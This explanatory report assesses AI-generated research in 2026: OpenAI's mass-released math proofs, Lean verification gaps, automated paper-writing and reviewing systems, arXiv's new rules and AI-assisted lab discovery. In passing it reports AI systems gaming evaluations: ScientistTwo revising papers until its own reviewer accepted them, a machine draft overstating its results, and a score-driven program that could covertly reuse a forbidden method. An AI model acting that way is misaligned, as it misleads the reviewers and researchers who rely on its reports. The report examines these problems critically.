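Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had published a much broader set of results from an unreleased model. The set contained 722 manuscripts, often several on the same problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

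Sources disagree about the number of results. Quanta Magazine counts 377 and Understanding AI counts 706. The calculations here use OpenAI's count of 372. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) use the same count in *On mass-produced math*, published four days after the release. They report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%.

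| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result OpenAI published | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last two rows overlap but measure different things, because a Lean proof can be complete and still cover only a special case.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI paid for about 17 problems to get each claimed full solution, so each solution cost $1,700 to $17,000 before checking. That is cheap for research mathematics, but the estimate is for the release as a whole, and the most important result cost more.

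The model had little help, though people chose the problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most results came from one standard prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how many times the model tried the other problems.

#### Errors in the first four days

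OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, none of which had a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error, and the other two depended on a construction that the error invalidated. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

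Seventeen corrections for 722 manuscripts is not a reliable error rate, because four days is hardly enough time for experts to read one long paper properly. Some results also rely on others in the release. One is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It uses two new theorems from the release that nobody had confirmed, and if either is wrong, the proof fails.

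At the time of the analysis, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems, so the release as a whole had not yet met the first criterion.

#### The quasi-Riemann result

The most important result in the release is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model produced a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. In the critical strip, where the real part is between 0 and 1, the zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2. There are therefore none in the strip with a real part below 1/8 either, which leaves a quarter of it empty. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the strip's edge that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

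Under the new bound, the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10²⁴ could be off by roughly 10²¹, or about 5% of the total. The full hypothesis would reduce that possible error to about 10¹². Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University nevertheless says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker form.

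It is also one of the best-checked results in the release. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a trick. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check, and human experts have worked through the ideas. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, believes a second manuscript with the weaker bound of 11/12 is correct, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*.

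The experts found no new concepts in the proof, though mathematicians had expected such a result to need them. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Radziwiłł had developed for a different problem. An AI that knows the whole literature may have an advantage at finding links of this kind, and there may be many more to find.

OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it shouldn't be used as an example of what the model does in three hours with a simple prompt.

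### What a Lean check can miss

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, released on 8 September, shows how a claim can meet all four criteria and still mislead its readers. The equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down into a singularity, a point where quantities such as speed become infinite. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that the AI took 88 hours. TechSpot puts the computing bill in the millions of dollars.

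OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof together. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution but that the paper's argument is different. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

If the paper's argument differs from the Lean proof, a computer has verified only the Lean proof. Somebody who studies the paper to learn how the problem was solved could then be reading a mistake that the Lean proof does not contain. The four criteria would not catch this because none of them mentions an accompanying paper. When a laboratory publishes both, an assessor should ask a specialist to compare the main steps. The October manuscripts that came with Lean proofs need the same comparison.

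Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since claimed a stronger result, in which a singularity forms without any outside force on the fluid.

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claimed result on the Yang–Mills problem because OpenAI has kept the proof private. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework behind particle physics, and the prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that its lightest particle has a positive mass (the "mass gap"). On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved existence. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

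It is reasonable to be cautious about publishing a proof that may be faulty, but OpenAI had already announced the result. Assessors should leave it out of any count of solved problems until others can read the proof. On the same day, the company announced two other results and released the model's output for both. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around, to any number of dimensions. The other disproves the exponential time hypothesis, the idea that certain problems have no fast algorithm.

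### The dispute over unreadable proofs

In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed the open letter "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They argued that AI companies' rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. Revue21's *Maths et IA* (2026) lists Cédric Villani and Hugo Duminil-Copin among the signatories and describes a fear of results that are correct but incomprehensible.

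Mathematicians read proofs mainly to find methods they can use elsewhere. A 17-million-line file gives them a fact to rely on but no method, at least until somebody interprets it. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand.

Alpöge had anticipated this, writing that posting a massive unreadable text would obviously have been inappropriate, so he published only the Lean file. He has a point, since reading 250,000 pages of machine-written prose would have taken other people a great deal of time, while checking a Lean file takes mostly computer time. Conrad's objection is harder to answer, because Alpöge could have waited until he understood the proof. But waiting would have kept a correct proof of the field's most famous problem from others who might explain it.

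Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the companies were doing only one part of the job. He had been leading a project, funded by a five-year grant, to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of copies of Claude did this in eleven days, writing 13 million lines. Buzzard compiled the code, but he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the Lean version added certainty but no new ideas.

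Other complaints are about access. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped assemble asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but refused this request, saying it had to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to speed up development of tools for the field. A mathematician checking a proof from one of these models still can't query the model about it.

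Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the exponential time hypothesis, made the same point in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). He said that people who solve a problem also share their thinking, which is often worth more than the solution, and that access to the model would be the closest substitute for that thinking.

### The contest over elliptic curves

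On 19 November, the day before the Riemann announcement, Quanta Magazine published an item headed "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The race was to find an elliptic curve with the highest possible rank, and people appear to have retaken the lead from AI.

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. In some of its solutions, x and y are both fractions, and a rule combines two such solutions to give another. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, leaving aside those that yield only finitely many solutions when repeatedly combined with themselves. Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high the rank can be, and curves of high rank are very hard to find.

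A claimed record for the rank of an elliptic curve is easy to verify without Lean. The finder publishes the curve and a list of points, and anybody can put the numbers into the equation to check that the points lie on the curve. They can then calculate the regulator, which is zero if some of the points can be built from the others. For example, the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard lists 31 points for *curve #302* and a regulator far from zero, so the curve's rank is at least 31.

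| Date | Rank, at least | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 20 August 2026 | 30 | Claude, with Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 23 August 2026 | 31 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* explains that the 2024 record was the first improvement in 18 years. Claude's team then improved it twice in four days, and Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* says that a fairly simple prompt was enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that had set the problem as a test for AI, lists it as solved by "human + AI".

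On 17 October the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) posted that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li had regained the record. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the curve with its 32 points, credits all three, and does not mention an AI system. If they did not use one, two of the world's leading specialists and a colleague beat Claude's best curve in eight weeks.

The contest is better evidence about people than most AI results in mathematics, because both sides worked on the same task and nobody could dispute the score. It shows that specialists could still beat the machine at one task in October 2026. But that task rewards clever searching more than proof, and the result gives little guidance about the rest of mathematics, as the announcement the next day made clear.

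### Which mathematicians AI has overtaken

AI has passed the best individual mathematician at proving theorems. No mathematician has settled anything like 150 open problems across most areas of the subject. That figure would still be extraordinary even if half of OpenAI's formal statements turned out to be wrong. Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist, says in Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* that AI is already better than him at almost everything he does.

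AI has also solved some problems that no mathematician had. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann result, which everyone who tried had failed to prove. The full hypothesis had been open for 167 years, but a mathematician working with Claude solved it, not an AI alone. Neither case shows that AI reliably does better than mathematicians. OpenAI published nothing on about nine in ten of the problems it posed, but people hadn't solved those either, so these failures don't count as losses to people. AI did lose to people on the elliptic curves, though the loss was a narrow one.

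Choosing problems is a separate skill from solving them, and these results don't test it. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, Epoch AI set the task about curves, and OpenAI gave its model a list of problems. A good mathematician also invents questions that turn out to matter, and it can take decades to find out which ones matter.

It is too early to judge whether AI can build theory, meaning develop new concepts that let others solve problems nobody had thought of. The quasi-Riemann proof made a real contribution by joining existing ideas in a way that experts had missed, but Dunn and his colleagues did not find a new concept in it. The proof of the full hypothesis may contain some, but mathematicians will have to study it to find them.

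AI is still worse than an ordinary professional mathematician at explaining proofs. A competent mathematician can usually tell a colleague in an hour why a proof works. Claude's best attempt at an explanation for the Riemann hypothesis ran to a quarter of a million pages, and OpenAI published a paper on Navier–Stokes that does not describe the proof its computers checked. The clearest accounts of the quasi-Riemann proof have come from the number theorists whose methods it used.

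## Judging machine-written research papers

A computer can check a proof, but no such check exists for most research papers. Their claims rest on experiments, and a reader has to judge whether the experiments were sound and the result was new. AI systems have gone furthest toward writing whole papers in machine learning, where the experiments need only a computer.

### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

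Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed The AI Scientist. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a version that works in six steps and needs only a broad theme from its users.

1. Idea. A language model proposes research projects, each with a problem, a new method and an expected outcome.
2. Literature search. The system looks for similar work in online databases of papers and discards ideas that are too close to it.
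3. Experiments. The model writes code and runs it in four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which ones mattered. At each stage it tries many variants at once. When one crashes, the system records the error and may try to repair it. When one works, another model helps to decide whether to develop it further.
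4. Analysis. The system draws graphs from the results, and a model that can read images checks them for missing labels and misleading plots. It also repeats experiments from different random starting points to see how much the results vary.
5. Writing. A model fills in a conference template from the notes and graphs, then searches the literature again for papers to cite.
6. Automated review. A model writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It then plays the part of the area chair, who reads the reviews and makes the decision.

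A run takes from several hours to more than 15. The second step is less reliable than it looks because a search for similar papers can miss an old idea that has a different name in another field.

### The workshop test

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another of the main conferences. The conference leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to this beforehand, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that AI had written some of them, but not which ones.

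One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". That put it above the workshop's average threshold, which the other two did not reach. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the paper if the team had not withdrawn it. The team had planned to withdraw all three whatever the outcome.

The workshop had a low bar, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main conference. At a 70% acceptance rate, at least one of three ordinary human papers would be accepted about 97% of the time. The team's own researchers read the three machine-written papers and thought none was good enough for the main conference.

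People also helped choose the papers. At each stage the team kept the most promising outputs, and it picked the final three partly by checking that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with others and at a higher total cost, but somebody would still have had to find them. The one-in-three success rate covers only papers that experts had already selected, so the attempt count should include the outputs they discarded.

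### How well the automated reviewer predicts human decisions

Yamada and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on ICLR submissions because ICLR makes rejected submissions public as well as accepted ones. They compared the results with those of a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers.

| | One human committee against another | Automated reviewer against ICLR's 2025 decisions |
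|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for papers that deserved acceptance and one for papers that did not. A coin toss would score 50%. On this measure the automated reviewer does as well as human reviewers, but the comparison is rough because they judged papers from different conferences.

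However, human committees reject many papers that another committee would accept, while the automated reviewer accepts half of those that ICLR rejected. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers and 50 of them deserve acceptance. At the rates in the table, the automated reviewer would accept about 42 of the good papers and 494 of the bad ones, so only one in 13 of the papers it accepted would deserve it. A human committee would accept about 24 good papers and 162 bad ones, or one good paper in every eight accepted.

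*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) used the same reviewer on 70 runs of a successor system. Papers that reported better numerical results tended to receive higher scores, with a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The reviewer is therefore useful for comparing versions of a system, but not for deciding whether a particular paper is good enough to publish.

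### ScientistTwo's 72.1%

At Google, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system, ScientistTwo, 107 problems from papers accepted at three main conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. For each problem, ScientistTwo lists the weaknesses of the human method, proposes improvements and tests them until one beats the published result. It then writes a paper, which a program called ScholarPeer reviews, and runs further experiments to answer the criticisms.

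The system beat the human result on 86 of the 107 problems. A second program, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, rated 62 of the 86 resulting papers (72.1%) as meeting its acceptance standard, so 58% of all the problems led to an accepted paper. A run cost about $3,765 on average, so if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each accepted paper cost about $6,500.

#### A machine did the judging

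ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the papers, but ScientistTwo had revised them to pass ScholarPeer's review. Nam and colleagues therefore treat the Stanford program, which played no part in the revisions, as the fairer test. On 49 papers, a second round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 79.6% to 93.9%, while the Stanford program's rate fell from 73.5% to 69.4%. That is a drop of only two papers, but there is no sign that the second round improved the papers.

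The Stanford program does reject some papers, including all 46 from seven earlier AI systems. It accepted 97% of the human papers that ICML had named "spotlights", but only 69% of the papers that ScientistTwo produced from them. However, a conference had already accepted every human paper in this comparison. Without results for papers that conferences rejected, nobody can tell whether the 72.1% reflects a conference's standard or a much easier one.

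Nam and colleagues also asked nine experienced human reviewers to read 33 of the papers. On average, the reviewers rated them 3.7 out of 5 for overall maturity and readiness for a top conference, and judged them as good as accepted human papers. They preferred the experiments in ScientistTwo's papers but slightly preferred the methods in the human ones. This is better evidence than the 72.1% figure, although an assessor would want to know whether the reviewers could tell which papers were machine-written.

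#### Accepted human papers were the starting point

An accepted paper supplies a problem that reviewers already find interesting, a method that works, the code, and an agreed way to measure improvement. People had therefore made many of the hardest choices before ScientistTwo started. It then had to beat a known result, which it did by 25.2% on average. The median gain was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average.

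Some of the gain may also be luck. ScientistTwo tries many ideas on a benchmark, keeps the best one and reports its result on the same benchmark. An idea that happened to suit those datasets would look better than it is.

Nam and colleagues partly answer the worry about human inputs. ScientistTwo improved the human method by 10.9% on one problem, which was how to split text into pieces for a language model. When it then started from its own method, it gained another 9.6%, and then 8.2% more. So the system can build on its own work, at least on a problem that people had already set up.

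### Starting from the question alone

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed both advantages. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. The papers' authors wrote out their research questions without hinting at promising approaches. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to answer each question. The authors graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

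The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other looked for a signal inside a model that would reveal when new data differed from the data the model had learned from. When the few signals it tried failed, it concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

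The agents' own reviewing program accepted none of their drafts in about fifteen rounds, and its reviews included many of the objections the authors later made. The agents needed to redesign the study but added caveats instead, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found the Stanford Agentic Reviewer the most lenient of the reviewing tools, and it recommended accepting early drafts. This evidence comes from only two projects, but it casts doubt on the standard behind ScientistTwo's 72.1%.

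ScientistTwo also used Opus 4.8, for its coding, so the difference in results is unlikely to come from the underlying model alone. ScientistTwo had a better starting point and an easier judge, and its more elaborate procedure may also have helped. A good test of whether the procedure helped would be to give ScientistTwo only a research question and have the people who know the answer grade the result.

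Two rejections don't prove that the agents always fail, since a system that succeeded 58% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 18% of the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But the grades were far below acceptance, and a run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions went wrong in much the same ways. Companies have released stronger models since. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, surveyed work up to June 2026 and also concluded that fully automated systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major venues.

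### What acceptance, citations and paper counts measure

Acceptance means that a few reviewers, usually with a few hours each, thought a paper was good enough. The NeurIPS conference tells reviewers to examine the main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. In experiments in 2014 and 2021, it had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

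Those two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers, with 125 papers in common. Each committee then rejects half of the papers the other accepts, and they disagree about 250 papers, a quarter of the total. Committees choosing at random would have had about 63 accepted papers in common, so peer review is noisy but much better than chance.

Anyone who can produce papers cheaply can exploit this noise. Kong and colleagues put the cost of a paper from The AI Scientist at roughly $15. Suppose a poor paper has a 5% chance of being accepted. Someone who submitted 50 of them, for $750, would have a 92% chance of at least one acceptance, and could announce that one without mentioning the rest. The extra submissions also leave reviewers less time for each paper, which makes the noise worse.

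Citation counts measure how often other authors cite a paper, which they may do because they used its results, because everybody cites it, or to say that it is wrong. Citations take years to build up, so the count is little help with a new paper. It also becomes less informative when machines write the citing papers. The AI Scientist searches for references while it writes, so a citation may show only that the search returned a plausible title. Somebody with a hundred generated papers could also have each one cite the others.

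The number of papers somebody publishes used to be evidence of effort, if not of quality. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers a person could submit to arXiv, the site where many scientists post work before peer review. Kong and colleagues describe a system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Some of the increase must come from scientists who use AI to do good work faster, but we can't tell from the count how much comes from them and how much from people who use it to produce more papers of little value.

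### What arXiv now allows

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the work is of scientific interest. Its moderators are volunteers, and Gault (2026) reports that they see more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more single studies split into several papers. The site has tightened its rules four times in about a year.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Computer science reviews and opinion papers must pass peer review elsewhere first |
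| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each author may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration |

The ban requires what arXiv calls "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist. CERN Courier (2026) gives another example, a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator must flag the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. After the one-year ban, arXiv will take their work only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it.

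Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The ban also catches only carelessness, so a machine-written paper with genuine references and a worthless result would not trigger it.

The monthly limit directly restricts volume. One person would need 50 months to post the 100 papers that the system in Kong and colleagues' survey wrote in under ten days. The Insider (2026) notes that rejected papers count toward the limit, but a joint paper counts only against the author who uploads it, so a group could post more by sharing the uploading. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out the right practice.

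All of these rules make human authors responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. The rules are harder to apply to papers with no human author. Yamada and colleagues withdrew their machine-written paper because they did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating such work.

### Five checks for a paper

A reader who wants to know whether a machine-written paper is any good should do what reviewers seldom have time for.

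1. Rerun the code, and read it. When Nam and colleagues audited 50 of ScientistTwo's papers before the final repairs, rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores in every case. But in 11 of the 50, the paper's description of the method did not match the code.
2. Check the data. Find out where it came from, who selected it and whether any of the test data was also in the training data. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study objected to small datasets and to examples that looked hand-picked.
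3. Test the claim on new data. It should be data that nobody, human or machine, used while choosing the method.
4. Search for the idea in earlier work, including under other names, and look up the references. In the same audit of ScientistTwo's papers, 19 of 1,840 references failed the check for invented ones.
5. Ask several experts who do not know the author. Mix the paper with human papers on the same subject, including some that a conference rejected, so that the experts' standard is visible.

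The first check is cheap and can end the matter early. The last is expensive, and two or three opinions will still be noisy.

### The checks applied to a paper on error diffusion

The Agentic Scientist, Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, helped write a paper that ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted as a talk. Unlike the workshop papers, it was a joint effort. People chose the topic, the benchmarks and the rules for a valid method, while the system proposed variants, wrote and ran the code, and drafted the manuscript. Lange and colleagues submitted only this paper, so they had no rejected papers to leave out.

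The topic is error diffusion, an alternative to backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to calculate how much each connection contributed to a mistake. In error diffusion, every artificial neuron receives the same overall error signal and adjusts its own connections using local information. This is closer to what a brain might do.

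The researchers checked that the code matched the ideas it was supposed to test and that it had produced the numbers in the tables. They had also forbidden hidden use of backpropagation, the usual method. This rule was important because a program told to raise its score could have reintroduced it, and a rerun would still have given the same results. The researchers were checking their own paper, so an outsider should repeat the checks.

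The data raises few concerns. The first experiments used two public collections of images, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, each with ten categories. Error diffusion reached 96.7% accuracy on the digits and 61.7% on the photographs, while guessing would score 10% on either. These results show that error diffusion can learn such tasks, but they don't justify switching to it from backpropagation, which can score much higher on the photographs.

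The researchers then applied error diffusion to a different kind of problem, controlling simulated robots and playing a survival game. The machine-written draft contained the claim that error diffusion "significantly exceeds" backpropagation on these tasks, which the researchers changed to "performs on par" after adding a proper statistical analysis. The method was less consistent on a humanoid robot and in the game. Since the system had also adapted the method to these tasks, a stricter test would fix every setting before trying the method on a task new to the system.

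The search for earlier work revealed more problems. The researchers removed several citations that did not support their claims and added important ones that the system had missed, including the original description of error diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page.

The conference's three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. The reviewer who recommended a weak reject thought the paper might suit a neural network conference better and asked for clearer notation. Before submitting the paper, the researchers added text equal to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7%. They made larger changes in response to the reviews.

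The published paper is a modest contribution by people working with a machine. The machine's draft would have failed two of the five checks, because it overstated its comparison with backpropagation and left out the work it was extending.

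## Judging discoveries that need experiments

An AI system can propose a thousand new drugs in an afternoon, but researchers still have to make and test them. Cells take days to grow, clinical trials take years, and a bad idea costs as much to test as a good one. A single success may come from chance or a contaminated sample, so other laboratories have to repeat it before scientists can rely on it.

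When AI designs viruses, laboratory work soon becomes the bottleneck. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. According to CAS, which indexes chemical research, the new viruses overcame *E. coli* bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus the designs were based on, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not. CAS thinks making viable viruses is now a bigger barrier to such treatments than computing. As genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers must build and screen rises much faster than the computing needed to model them.

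### AI that proposes and people who test

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A researcher describes a goal, and several agents running on the company's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and rework the best ones.

The co-scientist's best-known test used an answer that was not yet public. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying how certain pieces of parasitic DNA get into many species of bacteria. They had found that the DNA travels in a shell that picks up tails from different viruses, and that each tail fits different bacteria. They gave the co-scientist the question and some background, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

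New Scientist later reported that the background included a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described this DNA as stealing viral tails. The co-scientist had combined published findings correctly, which is useful. But the group had spent much of its decade on experiments showing that the answer was true, and the system did none of them.

Another test compared the co-scientist's choices with an expert's. Gary Peltz, who studies liver scarring at Stanford, tried three kinds of drug that the co-scientist suggested and two that he picked himself. Two of the co-scientist's three suggestions reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue, and neither of Peltz's did. Five kinds of drug are too few to show that the co-scientist chooses better than Peltz. One specialist also told New Scientist that the successful drugs were already known to act against scarring.

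Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the results and proposes the next experiment. In 2025 FutureHouse asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, ranked drugs that might do this and planned the experiments. People did all the laboratory work, testing the drugs on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the data. A second round led to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months. Researchers had studied drugs of this class in similar cells before, and an effect in cultured cells does not show that a drug improves eyesight.

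FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific released Kosmos in November 2025. People give it a goal and a dataset, and over up to 12 hours it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of analysis code. It runs no new experiments. Its developers asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from its reports.

| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
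| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Kosmos got about four in ten of its interpretations wrong, and discoveries are usually interpretations. Its developers reported seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings that people had already made but Kosmos had not seen during the run, and four were new. Collaborators estimated that a long run did about six months of their work, but that estimate leaves out the time needed to find the errors.

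Protein design has produced a clearer score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Anthropic published the figures itself, but two outside laboratories did the testing. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* adds that some of the strongest designs bound several times more tightly than the best previously published result. An assessor would still want to know how many designs the laboratories tested for each target, because one success in five is much more impressive than one in five hundred. Binding is also only an early step toward a drug, which has to reach the right part of the body without doing serious harm.

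### Automated laboratories

Robots can do some of the lab work. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory chooses recipes for inorganic powders, mixes and heats the ingredients, and examines the products with X-rays. In 2023 its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target compounds, all supposedly new.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The robots had worked well, but in the team's view the automated analysis had misread many of the X-ray patterns used to identify what the robots had made. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than in the software's model of them.

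Measuring a quantity is easier to automate than identifying a new substance. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory, using the results of each round to plan the next. This work cut the cost of making a standard test protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials, and the goal was a single number the machines could measure.

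Most experiments are less repetitive. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that robots are not close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

### Drugs that have reached patients

Rentosertib is the best-known drug for which AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One of the company's programs selected the protein TNIK as the target, another generated molecules to block it, and chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them.

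In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China received either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Among the 18 patients on the highest dose, the amount of air they could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it fell by an average of 20 millilitres. The trial was designed mainly to check safety, and the groups were so small that the uncertainty ranges around the two averages overlap. The result justifies a larger trial, but it doesn't establish that the drug works.

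Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has stronger clinical evidence, but the case for crediting AI with its discovery is weaker. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in large final-stage trials. Chemists designed it with software that combines physics simulations and machine learning, but other researchers had already shown that its target mattered in the disease. Before counting a drug as an AI discovery, an assessor should ask whether AI found the target, the molecule or both.

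### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". A biologist in Copenhagen soon said that his group already knew about it.

SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that Anthropic's scientists told Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, using unfamiliar neighbouring genes as a clue. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours on a database of 1.94 billion clusters of related protein sequences. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, then narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates and finally to 20.

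One agent sent another to inspect the DNA just in front of an unusual group of these genes. The second agent read the sequence as plain text and noticed that a short motif kept recurring, although the instructions had not mentioned repeats. It called the region "spectacular" in its log, counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for human review.

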